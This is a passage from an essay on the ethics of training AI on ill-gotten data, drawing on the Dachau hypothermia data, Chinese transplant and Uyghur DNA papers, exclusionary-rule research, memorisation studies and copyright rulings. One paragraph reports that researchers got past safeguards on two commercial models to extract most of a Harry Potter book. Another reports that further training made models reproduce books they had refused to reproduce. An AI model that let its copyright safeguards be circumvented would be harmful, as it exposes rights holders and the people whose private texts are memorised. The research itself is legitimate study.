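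Nobody seems to have measured whether refusing papers changed what surgeons did. Campaigners for the group Doctors Against Forced Organ Harvesting credit international sanctions, including the "academic embargo", with moving China in the right direction (*Nobel Peace Prize nomination for Doctors Against Forced Organ Harvesting (DAFOH)*). In 2013 the leaders of China's 38 largest transplant centres promised in writing to stop using executed prisoners' organs. But foreign parliaments were also pressing China, and Israel and Spain had passed laws to stop their patients from going there for organs, so the embargo's contribution is unknown. The reform itself is in doubt, because the law still allowed surgeons to use prisoners' organs if the prisoners had consented, and *Analysis of official deceased organ donation data* (2019) questions whether China's official figures on voluntary donation are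 credible.

Robertson and Lavee (2022), in *Execution by organ procurement*, studied 71 papers by doctors in China about removing hearts and lungs. They concluded that the donors were not properly declared brain dead and that removing the organs killed them. Cook (2026), in *Doctors Linked to Unethical Organ Procurements Remain Active Across China*, a report for a campaign group, followed the doctors' careers and found over 100 of them still working, many as directors of transplant programmes. Only one international body had restricted papers by Chinese surgeons in response. International refusal has hardly been tried on these surgeons, so their careers can't show whether it would work.

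Refusal can also make abuse harder to find. Robertson and Lavee could identify the killings from the 71 papers only because the surgeons described their operations in them. Authors who expect editors to reject papers for such details can leave the details out.

### DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans

Yves Moreau, a geneticist at the Catholic University of Leuven in Belgium, has pressed journals to retract another group of papers, which report DNA profiles and face photographs of Uyghurs, Tibetans and other minorities whom the Chinese authorities keep under heavy surveillance. He argues that nobody can be sure these people consented freely, and that publication gives researchers credit for taking part in oppression. His second reason is close to the deterrence argument.

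By January 2024, Moreau and a few others had flagged 96 papers, and publishers had retracted 12, according to Nature's *Unethical studies on Chinese minority groups are being retracted* (2024). In 60% of the 96, at least one author worked in law enforcement. Publishers were still investigating 74, 47 of which carried no warning. In February 2024, *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 more at once (17 by a later count), which Hawkins (2024), in *Genetics journal retracts 18 papers from China due to human rights concerns*, called probably the largest mass retraction over human rights. In June 2024, *Scientific Reports* withdrew a study of 1,842 people in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, because a police officer may have been present when the team took blood. Two of the study's authors disagreed with the decision (Zhan, Adnan and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*).

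Publishers changed their policies too. Springer Nature now tells editors to take extra care over vulnerable groups, and the engineering publisher IEEE, which had no consent policy before September 2020, requires authors to confirm that they had consent. But consent forms are weak protection, because a police laboratory can easily meet a rule that requires only signatures. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist who spent 15 months in detention, signed forms stating that he gave blood freely. "How don't we sign it?" he asked Nature. "We are prisoners."

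Refusing the papers may influence a university geneticist who needs publications, but the police want DNA and face images to identify people, which they can do without publishing anything. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent* reports that over 20% of published studies in Chinese forensic population genetics from 2011 to 2018 focused on Uyghurs, who make up less than 1% of the population. Repeating that count for later years could show whether researchers were publishing less on Uyghurs, but not whether the police were collecting less data.

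Moreau's first campaign had a clearer result. In 2016 he learned that Kuwait had passed a law to collect DNA from all its citizens and visitors. He persuaded the European Society of Human Genetics to object publicly, newspapers covered the story, and Kuwait's parliament repealed the law a year later. Public criticism probably did more in Kuwait than any refusal to use data, since a government that answers to its citizens and needs visitors has reasons to avoid a scandal.

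### Illegally obtained evidence in American courts

For over a century, American judges have refused illegally obtained evidence as a way to control officers' conduct. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court ruled that federal prosecutors could not use papers that officers had taken from a man's home without a warrant. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), it extended this "exclusionary rule" to the states. Earlier judges stressed complicity, arguing that courts should not be party to lawbreaking, but the Court later relied mainly on deterrence. In 1960 it explained that the rule protects the constitutional right "by removing the incentive to disregard it". To protect people whom the police might otherwise search illegally, the Court accepts that a guilty defendant may go free.

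Researchers have struggled to measure whether the rule deters police. The law professor Dallin Oaks (1970) compared police records from Cincinnati before and after *Mapp* and found no clear change in arrests and seizures. He concluded that the data neither proved nor disproved deterrence. In 1976 the Supreme Court reviewed the studies and found that none had settled the question. Myron Orfield (1987) interviewed 26 narcotics officers in Chicago, who said that losing evidence in court had taught them the law and led them to seek warrants more often. Raymond Atkins and Paul Rubin (2003) found that crime rose in the states on which *Mapp* had imposed the rule, with larceny up by about 4% and assault by about 18%. That is indirect evidence that the police there had changed how they worked, though they may have given up some lawful searches as well as unlawful ones.

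Some officers adapted by lying. After *Mapp*, New York police more often swore that a suspect had dropped his drugs on the ground, where an officer could lawfully pick them up. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) that the rule does not deter officers who don't care about a conviction, such as those who search people to harass them. They are like the policeman in Xinjiang who has no interest in journals. In 1984 the Court let prosecutors use evidence from officers who had reasonably relied on a faulty warrant, since excluding it would not deter someone who believed he was obeying the law.

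The rule against using illegally obtained evidence in court probably has some effect on police who want convictions and expect judges to look closely at their searches, though even there the effect has been hard to prove. Judges also have advantages that an AI developer's customers lack. They know which officer made the search, they can question that officer under oath, and no rival court will accept the evidence they reject.

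### Deterring collectors of AI training data

The arguments over ill-gotten information apply to data from the internet too, as Douglas (2018), in *Should Internet Researchers Use Ill-Gotten Information?*, points out, including data from questionable or unknown sources. Deterrence may even have more to work with in AI than at Dachau, because developers collect data again and again. A developer who loses by one bad collection can change the next. Whether it will do so depends on a rough calculation:

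p × L > G

Here p is the chance that others discover the wrong, L is what the developer then loses, and G is what it gains from the wrong, including the money and time it saves. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will not commit the wrong if the left side is larger.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books comes to a little over $200 for each of the seven million copies in its library, far more than most books cost. But a company that had put its chance of being caught at one in ten would have expected to pay about $20 a copy, roughly the price of a new paperback, and would have had the books at once. The threat of a lawsuit still seems to have changed how Anthropic collected data. Judge Alsup wrote in his 2025 ruling that the company had become less keen on pirated books "for legal reasons", and it went on to buy and scan printed ones. However, it was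 responding to legal risk, not to customers who refused its models.

Secrecy keeps p low. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built the training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders found the voyeuristic photographs in ImageNet because anyone could download the dataset. If customers refuse only the models they know to be tainted, they will punish developers who publish their data rather than those who hide it. *Transplant International* put the burden of proof on the authors, who lost their paper because they would not document where the organs came from. Buyers of AI models could similarly insist on a record of provenance. Hardly anyone can document consent for a web crawl, though, and Ayup's forms show that a record can be false.

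Competition among developers also weakens refusal as a deterrent. Suppose it would cost a company $1 million to record people by deception, and ten developers would each pay $300,000 for a copy of the recordings. If six refuse, the other four still pay $1.2 million, so the recording stays profitable unless a seventh refuses. The first six would lose useful data without protecting anyone, unless they could count on others to join them, and each developer would do best if its rivals refused while it bought. A law that binds all ten avoids this problem. Orders to delete models built on such data might also avoid it, if regulators issued them often enough for developers to expect them.

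The collectors also differ in how they would respond to a refusal. A company that sells recordings to AI developers depends on those developers, so their refusal could stop it. Securus depends on prisons, which may want the monitoring and have little reason to refuse it on the prisoners' behalf. Unit 8200 uses its own model, so it needs no outside buyer, and a foreign developer who refused its recordings would deter nothing. A technology company that refused to supply the computing or the engineers might slow the work. The NIH finished examining people at Gila River long ago, and a student who avoids the Pima table today will not change what it did. At most, if many teachers dropped the table, the people who run data archives might be more careful about what they accept.

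Refusal could hurt the data labellers in Kenya whom it was meant to help, since they would lose their wages if developers stopped buying labels from Nairobi. Developers would have a reason to improve the job if customers required evidence of decent pay and care for workers before buying their models.

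## How much the knowledge is worth and whether it can be replaced

Refusing tainted data can hurt people who had nothing to do with the wrong. Arthur Caplan defended using the Dachau data in his 1988 column, writing that "the prevention of a death outweighs the protection of a memory", according to the Los Angeles Times. He argued that the prisoners had lost their dignity in the tanks forty years earlier and that nothing could change that. A doctor whose parents had survived the Holocaust, and who had seen children die of cold, wrote that saving even one child with the data would be worthwhile. John Hayward, who used the Dachau cooling curve to test survival suits, thought refusing it "would be equally bad".

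The argument from benefit is that the abuse is over, refusing to use the data helps none of the victims, and someone alive today could gain from it, so refusing adds to the harm already done. Cohen compares the data to a heart that a doctor has cut out of a patient, killing him. If another patient will die without a transplant, Cohen thinks that patient must get the heart, and that withholding it would be close to murder.

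The comparison is persuasive because the heart is healthy and the patient has no other. Cohen admits that it is more doubtful whether the Nazi data could save lives. The argument from benefit supports using data only if the data are sound and nothing else would serve as well. It is hard to establish both at once, because the best way to show that a result is sound is to reproduce it ethically, which makes the original data unnecessary.

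### Robert Berger's critique of the Dachau data

Robert Berger, the surgeon and Holocaust survivor who spoke at the Minnesota conference, published a detailed review of the Dachau experiments in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 1990. He said at the time that the data "cannot advance science or save human lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Dr. Robert Berger, who discredited Nazi medical experiments, dies at 86*. Mydske and Thomassen (2020) quote his main findings in *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients*. The doctors had no orderly plan and used inadequate methods, their report was "riddled with inconsistencies", and many of their conclusions did not follow from their facts. Berger also found evidence of falsified data.

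The times of death show how serious the inconsistencies were. Sigmund Rascher told Himmler that the men died after 53 to 100 minutes. According to Cohen, Leo Alexander found in Rascher's laboratory notes that it had taken between 80 minutes and five or six hours. The time of death is the most important number in the report for anyone who wants to know how long a person can survive in the sea. Cohen adds that Rascher may have improved his results to please Himmler. Rascher had reportedly also faked a drug called Polygal.

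The choice of subjects also made the data less reliable. Pozos reports that the doctors noticed emaciated men cooled faster. A curve based on starved prisoners therefore probably understates how long a well-fed fisherman would survive. The doctors also reported no significant difference in cooling rate between water at 2 °C and water at 12 °C, which they attributed to variation between the men. A body should lose heat faster in colder water, so they may have tested too few men, or too mixed a group, to detect the effect.

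Pozos replies that it is unfair to judge a 1942 report by present standards, because scientists then often published results from a handful of cases and did not use statistical tests of significance. He also points to later, ethical studies that reached the same results. One group tested whether a naked companion can rewarm a cold person. They knew of the Dachau result but considered it invalid, so they ran their own experiment on volunteers, cooling them much less than the Dachau prisoners were cooled. They too found that the method works poorly. Another study confirmed that modest amounts of alcohol do not change the rate of cooling.

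These confirmations show that the Dachau doctors did not invent everything. They do little for the argument from benefit, because a doctor who wants to know about body warming can now cite the experiment on volunteers. Only the coldest part of the Dachau record has no ethical experimental equivalent, because Pozos could cool his volunteers by only 2 °C. Cohen writes that Hayward trusted that part because it seemed to continue the curve from warmer temperatures. But Hayward could have extended the curve without Rascher's data. The data gave him some reassurance that the trend continued, but not much, because Rascher was untrustworthy.

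### Whether unethical science must be bad science

Some people have tried to avoid the dilemma by arguing that abusive experiments cannot produce good data. Arnold Relman, who refused to print Pozos's analysis, asked how anyone could believe such results. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who sat on a committee that reviewed research on people, observed that the ethical experiments he saw were scientifically sound and concluded that the Nazi experiments must have been unsound. That does not follow, because some unethical experiments may be sound even if every ethical one is.

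Data are poor when a study is badly designed or analysed, whatever the character of the person who ran it, according to an essay in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Caplan thinks the doctors who ran the cold experiments were experts trying to get valid data for the military, while inept sadists ran the so-called experiments in other camps.

Abuse can still spoil data. Starving men are poor substitutes for pilots, a frightened or ambitious doctor may report the results his patron wants, and outsiders cannot repeat a secret experiment. But a wrong can also make data better. People talk naturally when they don't know they are being recorded, which is one reason intercepted Palestinian calls were so useful for teaching a model spoken Arabic. Even a lie told over the phone shows how people speak. So although Berger could argue with some force that the Dachau data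 were worthless, that argument will rarely settle a dispute over training data, which depends more on whether something else could replace the data.

### Other ways to learn about cold and poison gas

Doctors had learned a good deal about cold from sources other than the Dachau experiments. *History of accidental hypothermia* (Guly, 2011) describes experiments that James Currie began after a shipwreck near Liverpool in 1790. He put people into cold water, then exposed them to cold air or placed them in a warm bath. He took their temperatures under the tongue, so he could not measure the core of the body. In 1875 another doctor, Reincke, described 17 men who had been out in extreme cold while drunk. Five had temperatures below 30 °C, and two of those survived, one after cooling to 24 °C. The Dachau doctors reported that men died at about that temperature.

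More evidence came from hospitals, where from the late 1930s doctors deliberately cooled patients in the hope of treating cancer, pain and schizophrenia. After the war, surgeons studied cooling because it protected the body while they stopped the circulation. Some of those patients may not have given what we would now call consent, so this evidence may have ethical problems too. Pozos notes that a Russian scientist had already reported rapid rewarming, the finding that impressed Alexander most, in animals in 1894.

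Using the Dachau data may even have hurt some patients. Mydske and Thomassen screened 2,302 articles to learn whether warming very cold patients before they reach hospital is dangerous. Only eight met their criteria, most were of poor quality, and none gave acceptable evidence of danger. Yet many doctors had long avoided warming such patients. Mydske and Thomassen suggest that some Dachau conclusions persisted despite the criticism, including the idea that continued cooling after rescue causes fatal heart rhythms. Later papers repeated the warning, mostly without references. It is hard to say how much of this caution came from Dachau, since a French army surgeon had warned against sudden warming after Napoleon's retreat from Moscow, and the Dachau report recommended hot baths.

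A dispute at the US Environmental Protection Agency over Nazi phosgene data raised the same question in a more practical form. A Nazi doctor had exposed 52 French prisoners to the gas and killed four. According to Cohen, the record did not give the victims' sex or weight, or say how the doctor had measured the fluid in their lungs. Todd Thorslund, whose firm had used the figures, replied that sick prisoners were a good guide for an agency that has to protect the most vulnerable people. Poor health among the subjects made results misleading for anyone interested in healthy pilots, but it could make the phosgene figures suitably cautious.

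Cohen criticises the agency for refusing the data when lives were at risk. But he also says that similar information was available from animals and from workers who had accidentally inhaled the gas, and that it was unclear whether the prisoners' data would have changed the estimate of a dangerous dose. If the safety limit would have been the same with or without the prisoners' data, using that data would have protected nobody. The agency could have found out only by calculating the limit both ways, which would have meant using the data.

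### Training with and without a source

AI developers can measure what a source is worth by training one model with it and another without it, keeping everything else the same. Researchers call this the leave-one-out method:

value of a source = score with it − score without it

Researchers face the agency's problem too, because they have to train on the disputed material to learn what it adds. In Norway, publishers' organisations complained to the government in late 2023 and demanded payment if developers used their works. The culture ministry wanted evidence before it designed a scheme. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that the National Library and two universities ran with the rights holders' permission. The researchers did not release the models trained on the publishers' works.

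They built a base corpus of about 40 billion words without the publishers' books and newspapers, and an extended one of about 82 billion words that included them. They trained 17 models in total, each with 7 billion weights, and tested them on 28 tasks such as translation, summarising and answering questions about Norway. To compare kinds of material, they also trained the base model for 10,000 more steps on different parts of the collection. The average scores changed as follows.

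| Material added | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| All the publishers' material (extended corpus) | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Books written in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Adding fiction lowered the average score, though it made the model's writing more varied, which few of the tests measured. The other gains are real but hard to attribute entirely to the publishers' material. The extended corpus also contained more foreign text, which the team added to keep the languages in proportion. The base model did not get the 10,000 extra training steps, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

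The benefit nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, and the remaining difference may not be statistically significant. De la Rosa and colleagues offer two explanations. Mistral may already have learned so much that more text of any kind added little. Or its makers, who have not disclosed their training data, may already have used similar material, in which case the experiment had no comparison model trained without it.

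After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to releasing even the models trained on the base corpus, which included some of their newspapers. The team removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which performed about as well.

### What respecting opt-outs costs

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how leaving out websites that refuse AI crawlers affects a model's performance. They took a large corpus of educational web pages and removed every page from a site whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, blocked the crawlers on their list, which cut 8% of the tokens. They then trained two small models, each with 1.5 billion weights, one on 100 billion tokens from the full corpus and the other on 100 billion from the filtered corpus. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model averaged 42.5% and the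 second 42.8%. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the text, the average was 42.6%.

The filtered model did worse on facts in tables and lists, and on spotting deliberately misleading claims. The clearest loss was in medicine. Fan and colleagues trained a model on about 1.6 trillion filtered tokens, then continued for another 100 billion, with or without the medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a public health and science test from 44.5% to 46.9%. The same change made no consistent difference to a model trained on only 100 billion tokens.

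Fan and colleagues recommend that developers respect opt-outs, and their results on general knowledge support this. But small models may be poorly suited to testing knowledge of rare facts. On MMLU, a broad four-choice exam, both of their models scored 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When the team asked questions drawn from *New York Times* articles, an existing model with half a billion weights got 24.4% right, while one from the same family with 7 billion got 36.4%. A bigger model picks up more detail, so it may also lose more when a developer removes a detailed source. Fan and colleagues leave open how the loss changes with model size.

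Their filter also left copies of much of the excluded material in the corpus. Of the documents, 0.354% shared a long identical passage with the *New York Times* before filtering and 0.267% still did afterwards, largely because other sites had republished the articles. If a hundred websites have posted a stolen diary, a developer who excludes the site that first posted it may see no loss of performance only because the diary is still in the corpus.

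Developers can also start with text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents eight terabytes of it, which is roughly two trillion tokens before any cleaning, at about four bytes per token. That is close to the size of the corpus behind one of the 2026 training runs described at the start, so a developer need not use disputed text just to get enough text. An open licence deals only with copyright, though. Someone has uploaded the Pima diabetes table with a public-domain label, and a developer who selected data by licence alone could include it.

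### One source among many

The value of a source depends on what other data a developer already has. In the Norwegian figures, newspapers alone raised the average by 6.37% and nonfiction books alone by 3.22%, but the two together raised it by only 6.52%. Adding the books therefore gains 3.22 points for a developer who has neither source, but only 0.15 for one who already has the newspapers. A model presumably learns many of the same things from both.

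A simple calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose that each document stating a certain fact has a 5% chance of teaching it to the model, independently of the others. If n documents state the fact, the chance that the model learns it is

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 100 documents, P is about 99.4%. Removing one of them lowers it by about 0.03 percentage points, so if that document is tainted, the developer loses almost nothing by leaving it out. If only one document states the fact, removing it lowers P from 5% to zero, a loss about 160 times as large. (Real documents copy one another, and developers can repeat an important one many times, so these numbers are only illustrative.)

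The calculation also shows how leave-one-out tests can mislead. Each of the 100 documents seems to be worth 0.03 points, or 3 points in total, but a developer who removed all of them would lose 99 points. Likewise, pirated books as a whole may matter to a model even if no single book does.

Fan and colleagues mention a fairer measure, the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a source adds over every possible order of adding the sources. For the Norwegian newspapers that is (6.37 + 3.30) / 2, or about 4.8 points, and for the nonfiction books (3.22 + 0.15) / 2, or about 1.7, which together make up the full 6.52. The Shapley value may be a better way to divide money among sources, but a developer deciding now whether to exclude the books needs to know what they add to the rest of the corpus. Exact Shapley values are also impractical for large models, because researchers must train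 on every combination of sources, and 20 sources make more than a million combinations.

### Rare medical and language data

Average scores are worst at measuring the value of data when the argument from benefit is strongest. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, two of them about a rare disease. Patient records that taught a model both answers would raise its score by only 0.2 percentage points, while chance alone can move the score of a model that gets about half the questions right by one or two points. The developer would conclude that the records were worthless, even though they could matter a great deal to patients with the disease. Researchers can write a test for the disease, but only if they already suspect that the records matter.

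Similarly, none of the tests in these studies measures how well a model understands a Palestinian dialect, so removing every conversation in it would probably leave the scores unchanged. Unit 8200's intercepted calls were hard to replace with existing data, but the army or anyone else could have paid willing speakers to record conversations, which would have been slower and more expensive. Hayward, by contrast, claimed that no ethical experiment could ever supply his data. Developers who say that no other data would work often mean only that the alternatives are more expensive.

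Whether the knowledge can be replaced matters because some rules on tainted data allow its use only when there is no alternative. People can disagree about what counts as an alternative, as surgeons have over the Pernkopf anatomical atlas, which depicts victims of the Nazis. A pirated book can usually be replaced by a bought copy with the same words, so the piracy only saves money. If the last speakers of a language have died, secret recordings may be all that remains of it, and refusing to use them would mean losing something that no money could replace.

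Test scores also don't measure who benefits. In Cohen's example, the heart goes to a dying patient, while a better language model for Unit 8200 helps an army watch the people whose calls it took. Caplan, who in 1988 was willing to use the Dachau data to save lives, rejects national security as a reason for using immorally acquired information. Even if Securus showed that recorded calls make its model better at flagging prisoners' conversations, the prisoners would have no reason to consider that a benefit.

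## Whether the taint carries over into a trained model

A developer who discovers tainted data after training can delete the files, but the data has already affected the model's weights. If any training on tainted data made a model unacceptable, one stolen diary among a trillion tokens would rule out the model, its answers and every later model built from it. But if only the files mattered, a company could steal data, train on it, and be blameless once it deleted the files.

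Whether the taint carries over depends on which reasons for not using the data are also reasons for not using the model, and that depends on what the model took from the data. Passing on a stolen diary exposes the diarist, so a model that recites the diary wrongs her again. A model that only picked up some spelling from it exposes nobody, although the company may still have gained from the theft, and other companies may notice.

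### An archive from a prison clinic

In a hypothetical corpus of ten million documents, 400 come from a prison clinic where a doctor tested drugs on men who could not refuse. One document is a page of psychiatric notes about a named prisoner. Someone leaked it years ago, and gossip sites reposted it so often that the corpus contains several hundred more copies.

Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to recite a passage by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. If the model gives each of 50 tokens from the notes a 98% chance, its chance of producing all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Anyone who typed the preceding lines would get the passage about once in three tries. At 50% per token, the model would produce it about once in a quadrillion tries.

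The archive also contains medical facts, which a model can learn without memorising any sentence. As before, suppose each document stating a fact has a 5% chance of teaching it to the model.

| Fact | Documents in the archive | Documents elsewhere | Chance of learning it | Chance without the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs interact dangerously | 40 | 0 | 87.1% | 0% |
| The highest safe dose of a drug | 40 | 10 | 92.3% | 40.1% |
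| Quinine can cause ringing in the ears | 40 | 200 | 99.9995% | 99.996% |

A model can describe the drug interaction only because of the experiments, though describing it exposes no prisoner. The archive made almost no difference to what the model can say about quinine, so a patient who asks about quinine gains almost nothing from the experiments. The safe dose falls in between, since about 43% (40.1 / 92.3) of the models that learn it would have learned it without the archive. There is no sharp line between facts a model learned only from a tainted source and facts it would have learned anyway.

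The percentages are invented, but the pattern is realistic. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, in every language tested and from early in training. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such studies, reports that performance falls non-linearly as knowledge gets rarer. Rare facts may still matter a good deal. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports a positive association between discovery and facts that occur exactly once in the training data. This is only an association, but it is a reason not to assume that a small source is unimportant.

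### How much models memorise

The best evidence about memorisation comes from books, because researchers can compare a model's output with the printed text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 publicly downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several of the developers had trained on. They moved along each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated its chance of producing the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if that chance was at least 0.1%, which is very high for an exact match of that length.

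Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book and of George Orwell's *1984*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it produced a nearly perfect copy of all 304 pages. By the same measure, it had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. A developer can truthfully say that its model memorises less than 1% of its training data, but that doesn't protect someone whose psychiatric notes are in the 1%.

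Developers have some control over how much a model memorises. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. Cooper and colleagues mention that removing duplicates from the corpus is one of the choices that affect memorisation. If the clinic corpus had contained the psychiatric notes once instead of several hundred times, the model would have been much less likely to reproduce them.

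Reciting a passage doesn't prove that a model learned it from a particular copy. Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It could not reproduce Ta-Nehisi Coates's own prose from *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but it could reproduce lines he quotes from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Many websites carry those lines, so Phi 4 probably learned them elsewhere. Reciting a passage is much stronger evidence of a tainted source when the passage comes from a private document that only one collector ever had.

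Companies train their commercial models to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and often filter the output too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four models sold in 2025. They recovered between 4.0% (GPT-4.1) and 95.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of the first Harry Potter book, and had to get past the safeguards on both of those models. In most of their experiments with in-copyright books, they recovered 10% or less of the book.

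A model that refuses to reproduce a text may still contain it in its weights. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, report that further training on other text led three leading models to reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) disputes the measure behind that figure, which pools matching words from 100 attempts at every excerpt. The critics have a point, because about 77% of the words counted came from matches of only five to nine words when Liu and colleagues tested models on authors left out of the further training. But Liu and colleagues also found exact runs of more than 460 words, which are too long to be chance matches.

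*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a law paper, points out that a failed attempt to extract a text doesn't show that the model has forgotten it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports that someone willing to make 100,000 attempts could extract about 12% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised another 68.5% that would take far more attempts to extract. The prisoner is not exposed if nobody can extract the notes, but a developer who relies on this is betting that nobody will find a better method.

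### Tracing a fact to its source

It is harder to trace a fact than a passage, because the model can state the fact in its own words. Researchers try to do it with training-data attribution, which estimates how an output would change if developers removed a training example or gave it more or less weight. The leave-one-out method would answer this directly, but it takes a whole training run for each example. A cheaper method, the influence function, starts from the finished model:

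change in loss on q ≈ (1/n) × g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

Here z is the training example, q is the output the researcher wants to explain, and n is the number of training examples. The list g(z) shows how slightly raising each weight would change the model's error on z, and g(q) does the same for q. H describes how these slopes change as the weights move. If the result is positive, removing z would probably have made the model worse at producing q. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

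*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the two main ways researchers check these estimates. Some train new models on random parts of the corpus and test whether the estimates predict those models' outputs. Others test whether a method ranks the documents known to support a fact highest. The two tests give conflicting results, and the reason is unclear because they also use different corpora, questions and tasks.

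Part of the reason may be that a document can state a fact without affecting whether the model learns it. In the clinic corpus, 240 documents mention that quinine causes ringing in the ears. A method that measures the effect of removing a single document should score each of them near zero, while a method that looks for supporting documents should rank them all highly. *DATE-LM* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, compares them with simple searches for matching text. Such a search could find all 240 documents, but it couldn't show that any of them was necessary for the model to learn the fact.

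*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim. A developer accused of using prison records might publish results from the method that attributed the least influence to the records, and the prisoners' lawyers might publish results from the one that attributed the most.

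Attribution is more convincing when it concerns a large group of documents and researchers confirm the result by retraining without them, as the Norwegian team did with newspapers and books. Even then, it shows only that the model depended on the documents. Finding out whether they are tainted requires checking their provenance. No attribution method can show what the developer would have collected in their place.

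### Whether a model contains copies

Courts have mostly considered a narrower question, whether a model contains copies of the works that its developer used. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself a form of copying (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). The German exception for text and data mining covered the copies that OpenAI made while preparing its training data, but the judges held that it did not cover the training itself.

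For its evidence, GEMA asked the chatbot for lyrics, such as the chorus of "Atemlos", and compared the answers with the originals, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The judges concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model (as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025) and said they did not need to know how memorisation works in detail. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025 (MME, 2026).

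The same regional court ruled for GEMA again in July 2026, against the music generator Suno, and *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a picture or song but loses some detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). They also found that Suno had got the songs from YouTube by circumventing restrictions on downloading. By the reasoning applied earlier to developers who disguise their crawlers, the recordings would be tainted even if Suno's model had memorised nothing.

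An English ruling in November 2025 seemed to contradict the Munich court's, but the two courts disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith wrote that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy", as quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory. But the law firm William Fry points out that Getty had not claimed they did. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making the weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright. The judge therefore did not have to weigh the kind of evidence that GEMA presented in Munich.

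Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because she thought this was a novel point on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", according to The National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that an adviser to the EU's highest court had suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles. That opinion concerns outputs, whereas the dispute between GEMA and OpenAI also concerns the model's weights.

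Whether a model inherits taint doesn't depend only on whether it contains copies of its training data. A developer who buys *Harry Potter* and trains on it has stolen nothing, even if the model ends up containing the book. Securus's model may contain no sentence from any prisoner's call, yet the prisoners had no acceptable way to refuse. Copies matter morally when sharing them is itself wrong, as it would be with the psychiatric notes. Anyone who shares the weights of a model that contains the notes also shares the notes, even if no user has asked for them. Cooper and colleagues guess conservatively that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, and each download may have included a copy of *Harry Potter*. For a novel, the worst result is lost sales. Distributing a million copies of a man's psychiatric notes would be a serious wrong, and the developer could not recall them.

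### Cascading unlawfulness in European data protection

European data protection law comes closer to the question of taint, because it covers how companies obtain personal data and what other companies may then do with it. The best-known dispute, which did not involve AI, concerned AZ Direct, an Austrian address publisher that was allowed to share people's names, addresses and dates of birth only for advertising. It passed them to CRIF, a credit agency, which used them to calculate credit scores without telling the people concerned. The privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian Data Protection Authority in March 2021.

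The authority ruled against CRIF in March 2023. MediaLaws' *Tainted Training Data and AI* describes the authority's reasoning as "cascading unlawfulness". If the first company had no right to pass the data on, nobody who received the data could lawfully use them, whatever their own reasons. Applied to AI, this reasoning would mean that one unlawful source could make a model permanently unlawful for everyone.

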